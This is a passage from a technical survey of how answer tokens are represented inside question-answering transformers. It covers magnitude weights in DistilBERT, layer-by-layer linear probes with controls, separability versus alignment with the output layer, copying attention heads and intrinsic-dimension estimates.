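The result fits the training loss, which should push the answer's start and end tokens away from the rest, since greater distances mean higher weights. If the start and end tokens also move close to each other, they have to share weight, like the close pair in Devriendt's example. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the tokens within correct answers are relatively similar in late layers, so the high average rank of the start and end tokens is a little surprising.

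Rarity within the input can't fully explain the answer tokens' weights in this example. Repeated words often have similar vectors and so share weight, which could favor "SQuAD", which occurs only once, over "question", which occurs four times in the question and passage together. But "dataset" occurs three times, and the occurrence that ends the answer still has one of the two highest weights. Rarity may contribute to the average over the 1,000 pairs, because many SQuAD answers are names or numbers.

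Bunch and colleagues also follow the CLS token through the layers. Its weight starts very negative and becomes quite positive, but the change begins only around layer 3 of 6. They suggest that DistilBERT needs many layers to build a good semantic understanding of its input. The definition of the weights supports a narrower reading. The other tokens contribute more than 1 at the position of CLS in the early layers and less than 1 later, so CLS and the other tokens have moved apart, which could happen without any gain in understanding.

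### What the measurement leaves open

The DistilBERT result takes up only a few paragraphs of a paper that is mainly about the mathematics of weights and outlier detection. Several results that would help to interpret it are missing:

- Averages for the other five layers. Bunch and colleagues write that the answer's vectors are "being pushed towards a boundary", which describes a change over layers, but the average covers only the last layer. The plots of earlier layers show one example.
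- Results at other values of t. The seven points on a line show how much a ranking can depend on this choice.
- The same measurement on DistilBERT before its question-answering training. If names and numbers already have high weights there, fine-tuning may have added little.
- Separate figures for right and wrong answers. When the model picks the wrong span, either the true start or the one it picked could have the high weight, and only the second would connect the weights to the model's choice.
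- The treatment of unanswerable questions.
- A comparison with a simpler measure, such as distance from the mean.

The unanswerable questions could affect the average considerably. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from SQuAD 2.0 would contain about 330 of them if drawn from the training set and about 500 if drawn from the development set. The researchers may have left them out, or they may have counted CLS as both start and end. If they counted CLS, it would account for a large part of the average, and its weight is quite positive in the last layer. The sample may also have had no unanswerable questions, since the paper cited for the dataset is the 2016 one on version 1.1, which has none.

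Before the learned factors apply, each DistilBERT vector has a length of about 27.7, so no two can be more than about 55 apart. If the learned factors are close to 1, every similarity at t = 0.01 is then at least 0.57. This is the small-t range, where weights favour points far from most others. The proof of the inverse-density approximation doesn't apply at t = 0.01, because with 120 tokens it would require every two tokens to be at least 478 apart.

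In their outlier experiments, by contrast, Bunch and colleagues tuned t separately for each dataset, trying values from 0.00001 to 50. They don't explain why they chose 0.01 for DistilBERT. A fixed t may also correspond to a different effective scale in each layer, because the learned factors can make the clouds larger or smaller. Roff and Willerton's limit would remove both problems, since it doesn't require choosing t and stays the same when all distances grow or shrink by the same factor.

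### A high weight and a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its output changes from one class to another, and the classifier is least sure about points near it. A start token that the span head picks with high probability is far from any such surface. So if the model works well, its answer tokens can't be on a boundary in this sense, whatever their weights are.

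Another small example shows that the weights measure something else. Suppose 119 tokens are all at a distance of 20 from each other. The start token would also be 20 from each of them, but it has moved a further 7 along w_s, at right angles to all the differences among the others. Its distance to each of them is now √(20² + 7²), or about 21.2. At t = 0.01, its weight is 0.068 and each of the others has a weight of 0.0097, so a 6% increase in distance has given it seven times the weight of any other token.

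Suppose instead that the token moves by 7 in a direction at right angles to w_s and w_e. All its distances are the same as in the previous example, and so is its weight of 0.068, but its start and end scores haven't changed. The token would rank first by weight, but the span head would be no more likely to choose it than before it moved.

The same conclusion follows because rotating or shifting a whole cloud leaves its weights unchanged, as Bunch and colleagues pointed out in 2020. If we rotated all the token vectors of a passage but not the span head, the model could give a completely different answer even though every weight stayed the same. The weights therefore can't determine which token the model chooses. They may still correlate with its choices, because training tends to move answer tokens away from the others along the directions that the span head uses.

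Two cautions in the 2020 paper apply to DistilBERT. The researchers note that "boundary" isn't well defined for a finite set of points, so by convention they count a point as interior if its weight is low enough. They also note that the weights can't distinguish a point near the boundary of a set from one outside it, because both have relatively high weights. An answer token at the 96th percentile may therefore be at the edge of the passage's cloud or well outside it. A position well outside seems more natural for a model that has to single out one token among 120.

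The weights' performance in practical tasks also fits this reading. In 2020, Bunch and colleagues used them to classify data and got results quite similar to those of k-nearest neighbours, which labels a point by the labels of the points closest to it. In 2021 they used high weights to detect outliers in 12 benchmark datasets. The probability that a random outlier scored higher than a random normal point ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. On the eight datasets with a published comparison, the weights did better than an earlier density-based method on four, worse on three and equally well on one. None of the 12 datasets had more than 33 numbers per point, though, so the tests don't show how well the weights work on vectors of 768 numbers.

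So the DistilBERT result is good evidence that start and end tokens are among the most outlying tokens of their input in the last layer. "Boundary" is a misleading word for that. The result is not evidence about whether one hyperplane could find the start tokens of many passages, because each weight depends only on distances within a single input.

### Later uses of magnitude

Research on learned representations has since also used magnitude to describe whole clouds of vectors. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues measure how varied a generative model's outputs are (*Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, 2023). They turn a set of texts, images or graphs into vectors and compute the set's magnitude at many scales, from t = 0 to the scale where the magnitude reaches about 95% of the number of points. Their measure of diversity is the area under the curve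 of magnitude plotted against t. A set with many near-copies has a small area because its magnitude grows slowly.

They argue that a measure at one fixed scale can miss differences at other scales. This objection also applies to the DistilBERT measurement, which used a single t. As a test, they predicted the curvature of artificial disks from the points on them. Predictions from the area under the magnitude curve had a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the best other method in their comparison.

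This approach could show whether a passage's tokens become more or less alike from layer to layer. It wouldn't identify which token stands out, because the magnitude is the sum of all the weights. In the 120-token example, the start token's weight rises from 0.010 to 0.068 when the token moves, but the magnitude remains 1.22 to two decimal places.

Huntsman and colleagues list Bunch and colleagues' 2021 paper among several that use magnitude to examine neural representations, and they also list applications in computer vision, optimisation and chemistry. They describe weights as excellent detectors of "boundary or outlier" points in Euclidean space, and keeping both possibilities open is appropriate for DistilBERT. More recently, *Cardinality augmented loss functions* (2026) adds magnitude to the loss used to train classifiers, and *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude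 Potential* (2026) uses it to study theoretically how well networks perform on data they weren't trained on.

Large clouds take a lot of computing because the calculation solves n equations in n unknowns for n points. Huntsman and colleagues needed special methods for sets of tens of thousands of points, but an input of 120 tokens doesn't require them. It would take very little computing to repeat the DistilBERT measurement for every layer, with and without fine-tuning, and compare the results with distance from the mean.

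## Testing each layer with a linear classifier

A linear classifier trained on tokens from many passages can test whether one hyperplane picks out start tokens whatever the passage is about, which the weighting vector can't test. Running such a probe on every layer would show at which layer the start and end tokens become separable across passages. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for an encoder fine-tuned on SQuAD, but closely related published tests show how to run it and how its results could mislead.

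### Setting up the probes

The experimenter runs questions and passages through a fine-tuned BERT-base and saves each token's hidden vector h after each of the 12 layers. For each layer, one probe is trained to find a direction v and a cutoff c such that v · h is above c for start tokens and below c for all other tokens. Another probe does the same for end tokens. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

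Each probe has 769 adjustable numbers, enough by Cover's count to fit any labelling of about five inputs of 150 tokens, so it must be scored on passages outside its training data. SQuAD has about 200 questions per article, and up to five of them are about the same paragraph. Splitting the data by article keeps each paragraph in either the training set or the test set. If the experimenter split the questions at random, many paragraphs would be in both sets, and the probe could score well by fitting particular names.

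The passages should also not have been used to fine-tune BERT, because Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning makes the geometry of the training data a less reliable guide to new data. SQuAD's development set would be suitable. Four fifths of it contains about 8,500 start tokens out of about 1.3 million.

The choice of loss determines which kind of separability the probe tests. Logistic regression treats every token as a separate yes-or-no case, so it looks for one cutoff that works in all passages, which is separability across passages in the strict sense. A softmax over the tokens of each passage, as in the span head, requires only that the start token a outscore the others in its own passage:

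v · (h_a − h_i) > 0 for every other token i

Any v that passes the strict test also passes this one, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. The span head's loss isn't affected by whether scores are higher overall in one passage than in another, so in the last layer a probe with a softmax could do much better than one with a common cutoff. The size of the gap between the two probes would show whether BERT has learned a common level that its training didn't require.

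Training the probe on the annotators' labels tests whether a layer contains the information needed to find the right answer, while training it on the model's own answers tests how early the model's final choice can be predicted. In the last layer, a softmax probe can match the model's choices almost perfectly, since w_s is one of the directions it could learn. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) also takes its labels from the model. It trains classifiers on a frozen model's intermediate vectors to predict whether a layer's top prediction matches the final layer's, and SQuAD is one of its tasks.

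The two kinds of label differ mainly on questions the model gets wrong. BERT-base misses the exact answer on about 19% of SQuAD's development questions. On those, the probes could show whether a middle layer favoured the right token before the model predicted a different one.

Repeated words are also a problem, because only one of the three occurrences of "detention" counts as the start. Griffiths and Musolesi left out questions whose answer text occurs more than once in the context, which made up about 9% of their data.

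### Choosing a score

In an input of 150 tokens, a probe that predicts "not the start" for every token is 99.3% accurate, so accuracy over tokens is useless. Better measures are the rank of the true start within its passage, the share of passages in which it ranks first, and exact match for the start and end together. Random guessing would rank the true start first in about 0.7% of passages.

These scores suit the softmax version. To test a single cutoff for all passages, the experimenter can rank the tokens of all held-out passages together, from highest classifier score to lowest. At each true start, precision is the share of tokens ranked at or above it that are true starts. Average precision is the mean of these values, and random ranking would give about 0.007.

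Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random start token scores higher than a random token that isn't a start. It can be high even when the probe is of little use. For example, if every start token scores higher than exactly 99% of the other tokens, AUROC is 0.99, but in a typical passage one or two wrong tokens still score higher than the start, and average precision is only about 0.23.

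In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish eight kinds of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, in text written by language models. They report both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only a step's position reached an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.937 for a probe on hidden vectors. The precision-recall areas were 0.279 and 0.742, a much wider gap. Start tokens are far rarer than any of the eight kinds of step, so the choice of measure matters even more for them.

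### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, with little help from what the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags had no linguistic meaning, a probe could learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

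On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on real tags are therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The table compares ELMo's two layers with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors as input.

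| Vectors | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | Small network, accuracy | Small network, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from layer 1 and use them to predict the tag. The same could happen in BERT, so a change in probe accuracy from one layer to the next might only reflect how easily the probe can identify words.

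Their control needs adapting for start tokens, because a random yes-or-no label for each word would mark several tokens in some passages and none in others. One solution is to give every vocabulary entry a random number and label the passage token with the highest number as the start. Each passage then has exactly one start, and the probe can find it only by memorising words.

Position needs its own control, since answers may be more common in some parts of a passage than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels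 among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled version in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

For start tokens, the experimenter could mark the token in one passage at the position where the answer starts in another. The marked positions would keep the same distribution but no longer depend on where the passage's own answer starts. Any success in predicting these labels would come from position alone.

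### Untrained, pretrained and question-blind models

Comparing the fine-tuned BERT with other versions of the network would show where the separability comes from. A BERT with random weights still passes on information about words and positions, and its attention mixes information between tokens. A probe on its vectors shows how separable the answer's start and end are when the network has not been trained.

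Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with one that has only been pretrained shows what question-answering training adds. Hulburd (2020), in *Exploring BERT Parameter Efficiency on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset v2.0*, came close to this comparison for the last layer by freezing BERT-base's attention and feed-forward weights and training only the span head and the scale factors and offsets of the layer normalisations (39,938 parameters). F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 53.1. It rose to 65.9 when Hulburd also trained the top layer, and was 76.3 when all the layers were trained.

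Half the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always abstains scores about 50, only slightly below the 53.1 of Hulburd's frozen model. The frozen model may have located very few answers, or it may have located more and lost points by giving answers to questions that have none. SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, would be a better dataset for this comparison.

The most important control for start tokens is to remove the question. Annotators often pick names, dates and numbers, so a probe could learn what answers usually look like. To measure this, the experimenter can run the fine-tuned model on the passage alone and train a new probe on its vectors. If a paragraph has five questions with different answers, this probe ranks the tokens the same way for all five and can put the right token first for at most one. When Siblini and colleagues blocked attention between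 question and passage in all 12 layers, exact match was around 13, which suggests how much such guessing can achieve.

SQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, which also allows a stricter test of the original probe. For each question, the experimenter compares the true start only with the starts of the answers to the paragraph's other questions. All these tokens look like answers, so guessing among five candidates would succeed 20% of the time. A probe that does much better must be using information that depends on the question.

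### The closest published tests

Griffiths and Musolesi trained linear probes to find the answer's start and end at each layer of models that process text from left to right. These models had no question-answering training, and the contexts were single sentences. In the four models the researchers trained themselves, F1 ranged from 10 to 26 across layers and model sizes. Probes on vectors from the transformer layers scored about 10 points higher than probes on the vectors that enter the first layer.

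The best layer for finding start and end tokens varied a lot in depth, even between similar models doing the same task. In the small version of GPT-2, it was the eleventh of 12 layers, with an F1 of 31.2, and in the medium version it was the seventeenth of 24, with an F1 of 35.1. In three sizes of Pythia, another family of text-generating models, the best layers were only 17%, 33% and 42% of the way through the network.

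The probes for the four home-trained models used only 500 examples, so each start probe had at most 500 start tokens to learn from, which is few for the largest model's 768-number vectors. The low F1 may be partly due to this shortage of training data. These scores also aren't comparable with the 24 to 26 that the researchers' random networks reached in their main experiment, because the input vectors in that experiment could adapt to the task.

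Cai and colleagues' test on answer boundaries in BERT-base is closer to the missing experiment, but it used single sentences instead of full passages.

Other researchers have trained classifiers on every layer to save computation. *RomeBERT* (2021) describes an earlier system, DeeBERT, which fine-tunes BERT, freezes it, and then trains a classifier on each intermediate layer, as in a probe experiment. At prediction time, the model stops at the first layer whose classifier is confident enough. These classifiers label a whole input rather than individual tokens. *Don't Read Too Much into It* (2020) applies a similar idea to question answering over many passages, but its classifiers predict whether a passage contains the answer, not where the answer is.

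### Objections to probing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the standard objection that high accuracy may come from the classifier's own capacity. Hewitt and Liang argue that if the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a large network trained on BERT's input vectors could in principle learn to answer the questions itself. A linear classifier that scores each token separately can't compare a passage token with the question, so if it finds the right start, the layers below it must have already made that comparison.

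Selectivity is also open to criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examines a probe that gets labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual measure, this small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to selectivity's assumption that the vectors can't contain random labels, so only the probe can have learned them.

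That assumption is doubtful because a random tag depends on the word, and hidden vectors usually identify the word. A high control score can mean that the probe memorises well, that the vectors make words easy to recognise, or both. In a layer-by-layer test, it is better to report the real and control scores separately for each layer, because the difference between them could rise either because the real score rose or because words became harder to recognise.

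Linear probes can also miss information. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on, a simple probe scored 89.0% and a small network scored 92.3%. The network may have found patterns that the simple probe couldn't express, though it scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. If a linear probe failed to find the answer's start in BERT's fourth layer, the layer might still contain that information in another form. But the failure would still be evidence against separability, which here means separation by a flat surface.

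A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. That requires an intervention.

### Applying the model's own span head to earlier layers

A newly trained probe can use any direction that separates the start tokens. The experimenter can also apply the model's own start vector w_s, unchanged, to the vectors from an earlier layer. This tests alignment with the output, or how far the vectors already point along the directions the span head uses.

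The results can be very different. Suppose that in the sixth layer the start tokens lie 10 units from the others along a direction at 80 degrees to w_s. A new probe finds that direction and uses the full gap of 10. Along w_s, the gap is only 10 × cos 80°, or about 1.7, and ordinary differences between tokens could easily hide it. Later layers would still have to turn the gap towards w_s before the span head could use it.

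Applying an output layer early makes sense only if its directions mean something similar in earlier layers. Some evidence suggests that they do in BERT. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) reports that BERT's word-prediction layer can accurately recover the input tokens from any hidden layer's vectors. After fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0, accuracy changed only in the last few layers. However, this result is about identifying input words, and fine-tuning might create the start and end directions only in those last layers.

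### Separability before alignment in language models

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured separability and alignment at every layer of language models that classify texts. They tested seven Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets. Three datasets involve classifying texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews, and three involve judging whether one statement follows from another. The prompt contained eight labeled examples, followed by a new text to classify.

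They took the hidden vector of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the label. They measured separability as the accuracy of logistic regression on held-out vectors, and output alignment as the accuracy of the model's output layer when applied directly to each layer's vectors. Several other measures compare the direction that separates the labels with the difference between the labels' output vectors.

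For two labels, they proved that

accuracy of the model ≤ best separability along any direction

The output layer compares the two labels along one fixed direction, so it can't do better than the best direction. It does equally well if its direction is the best one and no other word in the vocabulary scores higher than both labels.

In Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while the alignment measures stayed low at first and rose sharply in the middle and later layers. Without examples in the prompt, the vectors for positive and negative reviews were almost as separable, but the model's accuracy was about 80 points lower because the output layer couldn't turn the difference into the right label. Raising the number of examples from 4 to 24 improved alignment but hardly changed separability.

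Yang and colleagues then switched off two types of attention heads, the parallel attention computations within each layer. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which here are often labels from the examples. The researchers removed the 10% of heads that behaved most like each type.

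| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

Without induction heads, the model's accuracy was 2.50%, far below what guessing among the labels would give, so it must usually have produced words that weren't labels. Because the labels stayed largely separable even as alignment collapsed, this result is stronger evidence than the layer curves alone.

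Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the layer measurements and found the same order. Separability peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the last ones. The paper confirms the measurements more than it extends them to new cases, because it uses Llama-3-8B, one of the seven original models, and two of its three datasets were also in the original study. It reports the results as curves, without a table of numbers. It measures alignment by the cosine between hidden vectors and the correct label's output vector, which a few large coordinates can distort.

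### What to expect in a span model

If span models follow the same order, a newly trained start probe should succeed several layers before the model's own w_s does. In BERT-base, the new probe's score would rise in the middle layers, where van Aken and colleagues saw the question's token vectors group with those of the supporting sentence. The score for w_s would rise only in the last few layers, which Merchant and colleagues found SQuAD training changes the most. There are reasons to doubt this prediction.

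Whether a review is positive depends on the review alone, so a model can represent it early, even without knowing the task. But which token starts an answer depends on the question, so separability across passages can't appear until the network has compared the question with the passage, which may happen late. When Siblini and colleagues blocked attention between question and passage in the first ten layers, their model needed only the last two to make this comparison. Separability and alignment would both have had to develop within those two layers.

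Training also differs. Yang and colleagues studied pretrained models that already had output vectors for words like "positive" before being given the classification task. Fine-tuning a span model adjusts w_s and all the layers together, so the layers that find the start could also learn to mark it along w_s. The two scores would then rise in the same layers, and the prediction would be wrong.

Ramnath and colleagues couldn't identify the layer at which BERT distinguishes the answer "eight" from the nearby "four" in the passage about Super Bowl appearances. The same probes could settle this. For each of their 799 questions that ask for a number, the experimenter could check at every layer whether the start probe scores the right number above the other numbers in the passage. The probe could show where the difference between "eight" and "four" becomes reliable, even if the two stay close together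 in every plot.

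## Models that generate the answer instead of marking it

Llama, Gemma and most other current question-answering models have no span head. The prompt contains the passage and the question, often followed by a cue such as "Answer:", and the model writes its reply one token at a time. To choose each token, the output layer reads a single hidden vector, the one at the last position of the text so far. It has a vector u_v for every entry v in the vocabulary, and computes

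score of v = u_v · h_last

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model picks "detention", it appends that token to the text and repeats the process from the new last position, until it produces a token that ends the reply.

The output layer doesn't score any token in the passage. The model doesn't have to distinguish the three occurrences of "detention", and it can write a word that the passage doesn't contain.

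The last layer's vectors for the passage have no effect on the answer at all, because no later layer reads them. Passage tokens matter only through attention, when later positions take in values computed from the passage's vectors at the start of each layer. A training loss on the answer therefore doesn't push the passage's last-layer vectors anywhere, whereas a span head's loss pushes the start token along w_s. When the loss also covers the passage, as in pretraining, it rewards each vector for predicting the next word. So nothing in the output layer forces answer tokens to the edge of their cloud. (The GPT-2 models in van Aken and colleagues' 2019 study had a span head or a classifier, so they didn't work this way.)

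### When the passage comes before the question

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the passage comes before the question, the question can't affect the passage's vectors in any layer. For example, "detention" has the same vector in a given layer whether the question is about common punishments or about which countries use detention. A linear probe on these vectors could therefore learn only what answers usually look like.

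The order of the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 generating models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the question and options first, a gap of 14.72 points. In these models, the options' vectors can't contain anything from the passage if the options come first. The gap was 2.30 points in models that combine an encoder with a generating part, and 0.02 in encoders such as BERT. The encoder figure is weak evidence by itself, since a model that guesses would also show no gap.

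The interventions are more convincing. With the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.46%. With the options first, replacing the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy to 60.49%. These results don't show which order is better for copying an answer from a passage, because that task has no options.

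*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) describes two remedies for one-way attention. One is to repeat the passage in the prompt, which lets the second copy's tokens attend to everything before them. The other is to change the model so that tokens attend in both directions.

### Attention heads that copy

Some attention heads specialise in copying from the prompt. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual test for these "retrieval heads". Researchers hide an answer in a long text and count a head as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in the hidden answer. Fewer than 5% of heads typically behave like this, according to *DySCO* (2026).

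A model can find the relevant part of the context by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) identifies 16 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama model that match words in the question with the same words in the context, and then attend to what follows. Switching these heads off lowered the model's score on a long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4. The heads missed evidence that shared no tokens with the question.

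In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how three open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, copy answers from a passage. A model may already have the answer to a factual question stored in its weights, so they altered the passages for 1,000 questions. For example, one passage states that Netflix, rather than Apple, acquired Beats Music. A model that answers "Netflix" must have taken the name from the passage. In another version, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model has to answer from memory.

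They then looked for the components that carry the answer to the output:

1. Run the model on the question and the altered passage.
2. Run it again on a corrupted input, with unrelated words in place of the subject and the answer.
3. Take one component's output at the last position in the corrupted run and put it into the first run. Keep the other components at their original values, so that only this component's direct effect on the output changes.
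4. Compute 1 minus the probability of the original answer, and average this score over all questions.
5. Rank the components by their scores and replace the top ones together, adding more until the average score passes a threshold.

When the models answered from the passage, replacing about ten attention heads, or four to five whole attention layers, gave a score above 0.95 and left the original answer with an average probability below 0.05. When they answered from memory, a high score required replacing more than 30 heads or more than 15 layers.

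"About ten heads suffice" therefore means that replacing them is enough to remove the answer, not that they could produce it without the rest of the model. They also aren't the only bottleneck, because in Llama-3-8B the last layer's feed-forward step scored 0.9 by itself.

The result also holds for other questions. On NQ-Swap, a dataset of real questions with altered passages, removing the direct connections from the components found in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.12. Removing a random set lowered accuracy less.

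Basu and colleagues put the passage before the question in their prompts, so the passage's vectors couldn't depend on the question. Llama-3-8B still got 84% of the NQ-Swap questions right. A model can therefore extract answers without giving the start token a vector that marks it as the start. The question later determines which passage tokens receive attention.

### One head that points to the answer

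In each model, at least one of these heads concentrated its attention on the answer's tokens in the passage. Other heads also attended to the answer but spread more of their attention over other tokens. Basu and colleagues used a single concentrated head to find the source of an answer, a task called attribution. For each token the model generates, their method, AttnAttrib, takes the passage sentence that contains the head's highest attention value. It then ranks these sentences by that value.

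They compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives: asking the model to cite its source along with the answer, asking for the source afterwards, choosing the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. AttnAttrib did better on their own dataset, NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and the simpler questions in HotpotQA, where its F1 was about 20% higher. The table gives its F1 on HotpotQA by the number of reasoning steps, or hops, a question requires.

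| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

For comparison questions, F1 was only 0.14 when the model could write just "yes" or "no", but 0.48 when it also wrote supporting words from the passage. This makes sense for a copying head, since the passage usually contains no "yes" to copy. The models' answers improved by up to 9% when the prompt also included the sentences that AttnAttrib found.

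In two printed examples, the answer occurs several times in the passage, the same problem as with "detention", and the method selects the right occurrence. But the method returns whole sentences, so its scores don't measure how reliably the head picks out the exact start token.

A model can also attend strongly to a token without using it in its answer. When the models answered from memory, the attribution head still attended strongly to the replacement token in the passage. Multiplying the highest attention score in the passage by ten, across the heads of the top three attention layers, made the models answer 92% of these questions from the passage.

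### Do the selected tokens lie apart?

An attention head can select a token even if the token's vector lies among those of unselected tokens. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how separate the selected tokens are from the rest. They ran five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on ordinary text, with up to 1,024 tokens of context, and examined every head at the last position.

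For each head, they multiplied every token's value vector by its attention weight. They then summed the scaled vectors of the N tokens with the highest weights and measured how well distance from this sum separated those tokens from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

The selected tokens were easier to separate than random sets of the same size, but they didn't form a clean cluster. Many unselected tokens lay close to the sum, and some selected ones lay far from it. Part of the advantage over random sets may come from the attention weights, since scaling by them makes the selected vectors longer.

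The first token had a large effect on the score. In Llama-3.2-1B with N = 16, the score was about 0.6 without it and 0.15 with it. The first token often receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about, so researchers call it an attention sink. Its value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one and pointed slightly away from the others. Any study of answer tokens in these models should report results without the first token. The texts contained no questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether answer tokens would stand out more than other selected tokens.

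### What intrinsic dimension measures

Recent research on how token vectors are arranged in generative models often measures intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes three coordinates to locate each point in the room.

One common estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r_1, and its second-nearest neighbour, r_2. Suppose the points around a token fill a d-dimensional region evenly. The volume of a ball then grows as its radius to the power d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r_2, so the chance that it lies within r_2/x of the token is (1/x)^d. Therefore

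share of tokens with r_2/r_1 above x = x^(−d)

and, after taking logarithms,

d = −log(share of tokens with r_2/r_1 above x) / log x

If half the tokens have a ratio above 1.07, d is 0.693/0.068, or about 10. In two dimensions, half would have a ratio above 1.41. The estimator fits d to all the tokens' ratios. A related method, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth, and is less sensitive to noise.

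Intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to which points lie at the edge of a set. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and are all corners of their convex hull, while a filled disc has a dimension of 2 and most of its points are interior. The estimate also hardly changes if one token moves far from the rest, because that token contributes only one of the many ratios.

### How the dimension changes across layers

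In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the token clouds of single prompts, the kind of cloud Bunch and colleagues studied in DistilBERT. They used four generative models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They took 2,244 prompts from a varied text collection and cut each one to 1,024 tokens.

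The dimension was around 10. It generally rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell, although it peaked around layer 20 for one OPT prompt. Shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the peak, so the tokens of coherent text vary in fewer independent ways than the same tokens in random order. Prompts with a higher dimension tended to be harder for the model to predict.

By contrast, clouds made of one last-token vector from each of many prompts typically have a dimension of around 40, and shuffling lowers it. Results for one kind of cloud therefore can't substitute for results for the other. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend at least about 500 tokens for a reliable estimate, far more than the 120 or so in a typical SQuAD input.

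*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, with two generating models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers estimated the dimension around the tokens of each part of speech in 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words.

In ModernBERT, the dimension for function words such as "the" and "of" reached a broad plateau in the middle layers, before the peak for content words. In BigBird, all word classes had a peak at layer 13. Gemma's function words, verbs and adverbs peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while its nouns and adjectives peaked later. Llama had peaks at layers 9, 15 and 19, depending on the word class. In all four models, the classes became more alike in the last layers.

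Vallisa and colleagues also checked how much each token's nearest neighbours changed from layer to layer. In the encoders, function words largely kept their neighbours from the first layer, while in the middle layers of the generating models they changed neighbours more than other words did. The researchers suggest that a generating model can link "the" to its noun only after processing the noun, but that can't explain a change in the vector for "the", which never receives information from later words. A likelier reason is that the vector increasingly represents a prediction of the next word, as they report for the last layer.

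A linear classifier could tell function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy using only these geometric measurements, combined over the four models. Answers are often names, nouns or numbers, so answer tokens may differ from the average token simply because of their word class. A fair test would compare "detention" with other nouns in the passage.

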